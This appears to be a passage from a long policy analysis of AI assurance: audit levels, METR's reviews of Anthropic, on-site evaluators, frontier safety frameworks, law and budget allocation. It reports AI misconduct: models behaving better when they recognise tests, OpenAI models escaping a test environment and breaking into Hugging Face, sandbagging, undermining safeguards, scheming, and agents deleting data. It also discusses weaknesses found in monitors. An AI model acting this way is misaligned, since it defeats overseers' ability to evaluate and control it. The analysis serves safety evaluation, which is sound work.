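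That calculation assumes no false alarms. If the audit also wrongly flags a quarter of honest agents, a clean result lowers the risk only to 3.7%. Developers can measure false alarms by including innocent models in their practice games, and it seems wasteful to leave them out.

Internal evidence has already changed how one developer interpreted its own tests. In work reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published account of the model's testing, Anthropic suppressed activation patterns linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its ordinary scores had therefore made it look somewhat safer than it was, which Anthropic could not have learned from the model's answers alone.

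### The four levels of outside audit

Developers run most of these audits on their own models, so they may overlook something or have a reason to describe their results favourably. Outside audits address this problem, and Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors examine | Time | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
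| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Weeks | Problems elsewhere in the company, and facts it leaves out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | The whole company, with more non-public information | Months | Careful deception, and changes after the audit | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | The whole company, taking less on trust | Continuous | The most elaborate deception | Several million dollars a year |
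| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Continuous | In principle, little of importance | Several million dollars a year or more |

An AAL describes how much confidence people can have in an audit's conclusion, whereas a safety integrity level limits how often a system may fail. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's precautions are poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the best current practice and recommended it for advanced AI in general. They wanted the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

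The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers shows what the second level could add. The classifiers didn't run on the platforms that outside contractors used. An AAL-1 team could have tested the public product thoroughly without sending any requests by that route. Auditors who looked at the whole company could at least have asked which routes existed and whether the classifiers covered them all.

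An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A developer that replaces its model every three months and pays $450,000 for each new AAL-1 audit would spend $1.8 million a year. It could save money by repeating only the parts that the new model affects.

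### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up its own development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises Anthropic's warning threshold for this danger as progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

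METR read a private version of the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR also saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which also includes the computing power used in each area of training and forecasts for a future model.

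METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

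In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team put the speed-up at about two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with that uncertainty. More importantly, the assessment found that Anthropic had expressed more doubt in private than in public, which nobody could have learned by testing its products.

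Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and mark where the missing evidence mattered. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than having only Anthropic's.

An earlier review had a more visible effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

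The section on misalignment, which covers sabotage, got the much lighter of the two outside reviews, even though ordinary evidence is weakest for this property. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

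### Auditors inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside evaluators roughly the access that a developer's own risk staff have, usually in the developer's offices. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already admit inspectors this way. On site, evaluators can follow up an unexpected finding by asking the person who runs the system, and the developer can show them sensitive material without sending it elsewhere.

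The first trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. At $150 an hour, that work would cost about $18,000, not counting Anthropic's staff time. That is a low cost for finding weaknesses in a system that much of the evidence about sabotage depends on.

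The second trial was harder. Some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

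Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive facts but not unfavourable findings, and serious concerns would go to its board. These terms would prevent a veto like the one Anthropic held over the misalignment review.

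Evaluators on site may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and they take up the staff's time. They may also become less willing to criticise a developer after sharing an office with it for months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. It requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

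### Where each kind of audit repays its price

A rough calculation shows how large a possible loss must be to justify an audit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a habit of sabotage, and an audit would detect that habit 20% of the time. The audit then has a 1% chance of finding a real habit of sabotage. If the company can prevent the whole loss once it knows, the audit is worthwhile when the loss is more than 100 times the audit's price. An internal audit that takes 240 hours at $150 an hour costs $36,000, so the loss would have to exceed $3.6 million. For an outside audit at $450,000, the loss would have to exceed $45 million. False alarms would raise both thresholds.

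On these numbers, a coding company worth $20 million might pay for the internal audit, if it has the weights, but not for the outside one. If the model's developer has 1,000 business customers, a $450,000 audit costs it $450 per customer. The coding company would do better to choose a developer that publishes such audits than to commission its own.

An interpretability audit has the most to offer on sabotage, because the other evidence about sabotage is so weak. An outside audit for sabotage should concentrate on the monitoring and limits around the model, where the METR employee found weaknesses in three weeks. Auditors can check those even though nobody can yet read a model's aims from its activations.

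For biological weapons, an outside audit is worth the developer's money because the possible loss is enormous and the filter's coverage depends on internal company details. Auditors with the right expertise can also test the filter by attacking it. If the developer suspects that a model is hiding its knowledge of biology, results from the sandbagging game suggest that further training is a better check than reading activations.

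Truthful reporting needs less internal auditing, because comparing the agent's reports with an independent log already shows how often they are false. A probe is useful mainly for separating lies from mistakes. An internal audit is probably unnecessary for flattery, because AuditBench's auditing agent reliably found planted flattery through ordinary conversation.

House style doesn't need an audit, and neither an interpretability audit nor an outside audit is good value for deletions or secrets if ordinary software enforces the rules. The company would learn more by paying a security tester about $6,000 to spend a week trying to get past the approval service.

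## How do AI developers and lawmakers sort properties now?

While the coding company can weigh its seven properties against one another, a developer of the largest models has to choose for all its customers. The leading developers explain how they make this choice in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Each developer picks a few dangers, sets a capability threshold for each one, above which it has to add safeguards, and leaves the rest to its ordinary safety work.

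### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule for picking the dangers. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it measures for every major release, only if the risk passes five tests:

- plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
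- severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's cut-off for severity;
- net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement pass all five. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory tools and no human help.

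Of the coding company's seven properties, only the rule on biological weapons clearly passes. Deleting one company's database is far below the severity cut-off, and it isn't net new because careless employees have always been able to do it. Flattery would probably fail the last test even if its total harm were enormous, because the harm builds up slowly and people could in principle correct it. The test excludes slow harms that have a remedy, even if nobody would notice the harm in time to use it.

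OpenAI uses the term "research categories" for capabilities that worry it but don't meet all its criteria for routine testing. It is working on ways to measure them but does not yet test for them in every release. They include sandbagging and "undermining safeguards", which covers planting weaknesses in the code that restrains a model. Covert sabotage, probably the hardest property on OpenAI's list to get evidence about, is therefore measured less routinely than cyberattacks.

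This follows from the second test, which concerns the state of the evidence rather than the danger. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. That is a sensible reason not to run a bad test before every release, but a danger can be serious even when the tests for it are poor. A developer that ranks its whole safety budget this way will spend most on whatever it already knows how to measure. OpenAI partly makes up for this by requiring that, once a model reaches High in any tracked category, its safeguards withstand any tendency to undermine them that OpenAI has discovered. The requirement doesn't cover tendencies OpenAI has missed.

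Within the tracked categories, OpenAI gathers evidence in two stages. Every covered model goes through automated tests. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations, follow if a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. This saves a lot of money, but a model that the automated tests miss may never get a deep dive. If the automated tests flag 90% of the models over a threshold, and deep dives confirm 95% of those, the two stages together catch 85.5%. OpenAI also wants periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, which is the right remedy if those deep dives include some models that passed the tests.

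### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

The first version of the framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit the new criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations.

OpenAI did not specify which test persuasion had failed. Severity seems most likely, because a propaganda campaign that changes an election is serious but hard to convert into thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a campaign is also hard to call net new, because governments ran them long before 2021. Whether the harm is irremediable depends on whether one counts voters' opinions, which can change, or the election result, which usually stands.

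Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the revised framework for its clearer categories and its attention to threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, had concerns. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

The European Union's code of practice also names manipulation as a risk, and OpenAI put it back on its list as a result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 on how the company complies with Californian and European rules, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the first three. For manipulation, it has no risk tiers yet, calls its approach exploratory, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

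So manipulation is back on the list, but OpenAI still gathers much less evidence about it. That may be the right choice for a hosted model, because an influence campaign needs many messages, which give OpenAI's investigators many chances to notice it, and the company can close the accounts involved. Gathering less evidence would be a bad choice for a model with published weights, because the developer wouldn't see the messages.

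### What OpenAI did when a model reached the top level

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised little more for a Critical model than to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

In August 2026, within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and allowed work on Astra only under new security rules, so a significant number of Astra experiments stopped until they could comply.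 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice with these pauses and deserves some credit for them. But it was still defining its stricter security rules while it was developing the model that needed them. It therefore lost much of the value of a threshold, which comes from agreeing on the response before there is a product waiting.

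The two events also changed how OpenAI treats misalignment, which is not one of its tracked categories. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In its new monitoring system, detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. At that rate, monitoring $10 million of computing costs about $2 million, more than the price of four limited outside audits at $450,000 each.

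Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023. The five tests may therefore change, and it is unclear whether misalignment now passes them.

### Google DeepMind works backwards from the harm

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need for each. It calls these minimums critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, though its approach to misalignment is still exploratory.

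DeepMind reviews a safety case before it publicly releases a model that has reached one of these levels. In 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. A model that reaches a level therefore needs an argument for its safety as well as safeguards.

For models that seem further from the critical level, DeepMind relies on alert thresholds, which are easier to reach. If a model stays below one, DeepMind assumes that any models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also be below the critical level. This takes little effort, but it works only if abilities don't jump between rounds.

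In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues point out gaps between the categories. A malicious user working with a misaligned model doesn't fit neatly under either misuse or misalignment. DeepMind's framework also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, though DeepMind discusses them in other work. The coding agent's deletion of production data would be such a mistake, so DeepMind's critical levels would give the company no evidence about it.

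### Anthropic replaces fixed levels with arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, sets four thresholds and describes what a developer should be able to argue at each:

| Threshold | What the developer should argue |
| --- | --- |
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of biological or chemical weapons | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
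| The model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | The same, even for well-funded groups |
| People rely heavily on the model and give it wide access, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | The model will not commit such sabotage |
| The model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI | Neither users, staff with full access, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

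Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace was steady or slowing. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed but AI kept it at the old speed, AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count this, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of how much of the research AI is doing.

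Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Anthropic still uses the level names for its current protections. It found such lists too rigid for future models, and now asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, without prescribing how to make it.

The evidence it recommends on sabotage becomes more demanding as the risk grows. While sabotage is only just plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model is unable to do. Later, it will probably need a combination of:

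- restrictions and code review that limit the model's opportunities;
- tests showing that the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage;
- monitoring of what the model does inside the company;
- evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. Better detection can therefore make otherwise permanent harm repairable. At the highest threshold, AI may have done much of the research behind the safety argument, so the developer must also consider whether a model has tampered with the evidence.

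This is much narrower than what the coding company means by sabotage. A weakness in one customer's login check could ruin that customer without making a global catastrophe more likely.

### Is a strong argument better than a fixed level?

A list of controls written before a model exists can be wrong for that model. The developer may then spend months on a control that no longer matters, or meet every item on the list while a new danger goes unaddressed. Anthropic had a similar problem with tests, and in 2024 it stopped specifying them in advance because a fixed set might miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often.

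The fixed levels were also easier to change than they looked. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third safety level had to resist. Eight days later, it applied that level to a model for the first time. Anthropic's reason was that a few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk from large numbers of users getting past its filters. Still, a standard does not tightly bind a developer that can change it just before having to meet it.

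Outsiders can't easily catch a failure when a policy requires a strong argument instead of a particular control. Anyone who learns that a developer lacks a required control can call it a breach, but they can only disagree about how strong an argument is. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

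For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The company's policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge the conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. METR's reviews show that Anthropic sometimes does more than the minimum, but arguments about sabotage don't automatically go to an outside reviewer.

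In the same February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic also turned the strong arguments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It expects to meet those for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. Its separate reason for this change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

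It does promise to delay development in two situations. If it clearly has the lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant rivals can make strong arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions.

The worry about rivals is serious, but every developer can cite it, and each will find it easy to believe that the others are less careful. It is also separate from whether lists or arguments are the better standard, because Anthropic could have replaced the lists with arguments and still promised to stop whenever an argument failed. I would not treat the new standard's flexibility as a reason for the weaker promise.

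### How capability levels differ from safety integrity levels

A capability threshold applies to a whole model, whereas a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one function in a particular plant. A model rated High for cyberattack capability keeps that rating whether a customer gives it an empty test folder or passwords to a live database. Crossing the threshold mainly obliges the developer to add safeguards, while a SIL mainly sets how much rigour the function needs.

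Developers have good reason to grade capabilities, because a general-purpose model, unlike a shutdown valve, has more uses than anyone can list. So they ask what the worst users could do with it. But the grade doesn't cover the damage the coding company's own agent could do with its passwords, so the company has to grade that itself.

A capability grade is also harder to establish than a SIL, which engineers set from the consequences of failure. A developer has to test what its model can do, and a model that performs below its ability in tests gets a lower grade and therefore weaker safeguards. To account for this, OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on the model's ability, and it has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

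The frameworks set no failure rates like those for SILs. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but leaves its staff to choose a measurement and a pass mark for each one. A filter that lets through one attack in 100 and another that lets through one in 100,000 could both count as sufficient, although those rates correspond to the lowest and highest SILs.

Anthropic's policy requires more rigour at higher thresholds, especially for sabotage, which makes it closer to the older idea in that respect. But it doesn't define "strong" with a number either. A number would be hard to justify for most of these risks, since developers have few failures to count. They could at least publish the pass marks for what they can measure, such as the share of attacks that get past a filter.

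Another difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic can take competitors' models into account, whereas a chemical plant's SIL is not lowered because the plant next door is dangerous. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, but if a decision depends heavily on this argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

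### Six reviewers and one safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives some idea of how well a developer's argument, here for Gemini 2.5 Pro, withstands review by people from older safety industries. Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. At $150 an hour, their labour would cost about $94,000, well below the estimate for even a limited outside audit. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents.

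DeepMind's argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests of both.

Most of DeepMind's experimental evidence supports the second step. Barrett and colleagues found that this evidence moderately supports the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supports the more important claim that the model lacks them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and its stealth tests were less independent of one another than you would expect from their number.

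The first step had much less support. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model would need similar skill. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents, which involved no stealth. They also doubted the comparison with employees, because copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once and can produce more work than people can check.

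Neglecting the first step limits how confident a developer can be in the conclusion. Suppose DeepMind were 80% sure of the first step and 95% sure of the second. The doubts might add up, so its confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 75%. Better tests that raised the second figure to 99% would lift that minimum to 79%, while raising the first figure to 90% would lift it to 85%. More testing of Gemini can't raise the first figure, because that doubt is about how severe harm happens.

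The reviewers had rated the problem as highly critical on the carmakers' scales, so they expected a hazard analysis, safety requirements derived from it, and a description of the whole system. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. They also wanted evidence about DeepMind's organisation and working methods, as regulators in aviation and nuclear power would. DeepMind had listed weaknesses in its own argument, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

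DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. In DeepMind's defence, Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether it used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research, which doesn't need a full set of engineering records. The mismatch they found would be much more serious if DeepMind had relied on the safety case to deploy the model. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

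The review also suggests how later reviews could cost less. The missing definitions and system description were obvious at the start, so with closer contact the team could have rejected the safety case early and asked for them before analysing anything else. A reviewer with a small budget should probably check what the claim means and which system it covers before weighing any test results.

### What the law requires

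The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires developers to scrutinize each risk, and document that work, in proportion to the size of the risk. A developer can do less for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, and it doesn't need independent evaluators for that model. For other models, it must bring in independent evaluators unless it searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

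The code also asks developers to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI does this for cyberattacks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the third tier has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. This record is close to a small safety case, and it is probably the part of the European approach that most improves the evidence.

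American state laws assign duties mainly by developer rather than by safety property. California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds, their safeguards and their use of outside assessors. The law doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

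Sorting by company size spares small companies from requirements they might not be able to meet, and the most capable models come from large companies. But the severity of a failure doesn't depend on the size of the company that caused it. A start-up could remove the safeguards from someone else's published model by retraining it and still be far below the revenue threshold.

Illinois goes further and will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much these audits add will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own main procedures, not whether the results were safe. Such an audit could find that a developer had kept every promise in its framework without checking whether the framework covers the right dangers. Auditors who were also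 allowed to challenge the choice of dangers would be more useful, but they would need much more expertise.

### A common hazard scale

Developers' thresholds are hard to compare even when they cover the same danger. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both concern people with basic technical training, so a model that crosses one will probably be close to the other. Their thresholds for AI research are far apart. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, while one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold could be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of that definition of Critical.

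*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal of November 2026, would introduce a common hazard scale modelled on nuclear and biosafety categories. Those two sets of categories work differently, in ways that matter for assurance.

Anthropic loosely based its original safety levels on biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and mainly determine containment. A laboratory that works with Ebola needs sealed rooms and air-supplied suits, while one that works with harmless bacteria needs little more than a sink and a clean bench.

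The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident at a Category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site, at a Category 2 facility across the site, and at a Category 3 facility only nearby. Analysts base the category largely on the amount and type of radioactive material, and assume that the safeguards do nothing. The greater the hazard, the more thoroughly the operator must then analyse the facility's safety.

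The nuclear system is the better guide for deciding how much evidence to require, because its categories affect how thorough the safety analysis must be. Ignoring the safeguards at first also prevents a developer from claiming a low category by relying on a filter that nobody has properly tested.

A shared scale is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear material because nobody can weigh a dangerous ability like plutonium. A model's abilities can also grow after grading if someone gives it better tools or more computing time. The scale would therefore need rules for regrading, and someone other than the developer to apply them. The coding company would still have to grade its own rules on deletion, secrets and flattery, since a scale for catastrophes would put all three at or near the bottom.

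## How would a fixed budget be divided?

Even if the coding company grades all seven properties itself, the grades won't determine how much it should spend on each one. It may make sense to spend little on a severe failure that no check can find and more on a milder one that a cheap check would prevent. The company has to estimate what each check is worth. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the amounts and probabilities in the company's example are illustrative.

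### What a check is worth

A check's value is roughly the chance that a fault exists, times the chance that the check finds it, times the loss the company then avoids, minus the price. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has a fault, an audit would find it 60% of the time, and the fault would do $100 million of damage. The audit prevents an expected loss of $3 million, so it is worth buying for $1 million. But if staff would notice the fault anyway and undo it after $200,000 of harm, the audit prevents an expected loss of only $6,000.

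In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest et al., 2025) calculates it for a neural network that detects defects in X-ray images of welds. A builder can rely on the network, pay an inspector £350 per image to check every image, or send the inspector only the images that the network flags as showing a serious defect. In tests, the network correctly identified all 60 welds with "lack of penetration", where the metal has not fused deeply enough, but misclassified 8 of 45 welds with gas bubbles.

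Further testing was worth most for the weld defect called lack of penetration, at up to £5,107 for 100 images of it. The builder's options for that defect had similar expected costs, so a small change in the network's estimated reliability could change which option was best. For sound welds, more testing was worth nothing because the builder would make the same choice anyway. Money for checks should therefore go where the results could change a decision, which may not be where people are most uncertain.

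### Severity, reversibility and detectability in one expression

The loss from a fault can be written as:

loss = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to repair) + harm that nobody can undo

More severe faults do harm faster and leave more permanent damage. Better detection shortens the time to find a fault, and reversibility shortens the time to repair it and reduces the permanent damage. In the audit example, a fault that does $100,000 of harm a day costs $200,000 if staff find and repair it in two days, and $100 million if it lasts 1,000 days. Two equally severe faults could therefore cause very different losses simply because one lasts longer.

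Detecting a fault limits the loss only if the warning reaches someone who understands it and can stop the system. Faulty code at Knight Capital cost the firm about $10 million a minute. According to the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

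Other failures are fast and hard to repair. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped months of editing on a Swedish competition show. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. A working backup would have prevented most of the loss, while faster detection would hardly have helped.

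The expression assumes a constant rate of harm. Sabotaged code may do more harm each month as other people build on it, in which case the company should estimate each month's harm separately and add up the estimates.

### Where the next dollar should go

A fixed budget prevents the most expected harm when the last dollar spent on each property prevents the same amount. If another dollar would prevent $5 of harm from leaks but only $2 from flattery, the company should move money from flattery to leaks until the two amounts are equal. Moving money evens them out because each extra dollar spent on a property usually prevents less harm than the one before.

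Suppose outside specialists charge $15,000 a week to look for gaps in an AI company's filter on biological weapons. The company estimates a one in 100,000 chance that a gap leads to a biological attack this year, and $20 billion in damage if it does, so the expected loss is $200,000.

| Week | Chance of having found the gap by then | Extra expected loss prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | $50,000 |
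| 2 | 40% | $30,000 |
| 3 | 50% | $20,000 |
| 4 | 55% | $10,000 |

The fourth week costs more than the losses it prevents. The third week returns $1.33 per dollar, so it is worth buying only if the company can't get a higher return elsewhere.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, compared ways to divide a fixed testing budget, using 824 recorded runs of an airline's customer-service agent on 70 tasks. They scored each task's impact from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. With a budget of 50 runs, their method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, while spreading the runs evenly found 25%. A simpler rule, which usually chose the task with the highest impact times observed failure rate, found 82%. The advantage over even spreading shrank as the budget grew.

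This is good evidence for weighting tests by impact, at least when failures are common enough to appear in 50 runs. But the score gives full credit every time the same task fails, even though developers usually learn less from a repeated failure than from the first.

Equal returns are harder to reach when evidence can't be bought in small amounts. A proof covering half of the approval service may leave the dangerous half unproved, and an audit has a minimum price. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) discusses an older result by Radner and Stiglitz that a little information can be worth nothing because it changes no decision. Suppose the company would withdraw its agent only if the chance of sabotage rose above 10%. The chance starts at 5%, and a bad result from a weak test would raise it to 8%. That test alone is worthless, but bad results from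 two independent such tests would raise the chance to 12.6%, so buying both might be worthwhile.

Whitmeyer also proves that returns do diminish if the decision-maker can choose the most useful evidence for each amount of effort. A company that buys ready-made audits rarely has that choice. Before paying for a weak check, it should decide what it would do differently after a bad result.

### The British rule of gross disproportion

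Equalizing returns determines how to divide a budget, but not whether the budget is large enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that frontier AI developers have no standard for how much assurance is enough. British safety law addresses this with a general rule that employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The rule comes from a 1949 case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, contrasts it with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

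HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* considers a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance is one in 100,000 a year over 25 years, so eliminating the danger is worth £9,283. Because the accident would be so severe, the owner might have to spend up to about ten times that, around £93,000, before the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for this multiple, but its rules of thumb are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

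HSE also refuses to consider whether a particular company can afford a measure. Suppose a $45,000 check would prevent $10,000 of expected harm to the public, and the appropriate disproportion factor is 10. A company that divides a fixed budget by returns would skip the check, but under ALARP it would have to find the money. The two rules therefore work best together, with equal returns setting the order of spending and gross disproportion determining whether the company can stop when the budget runs out.

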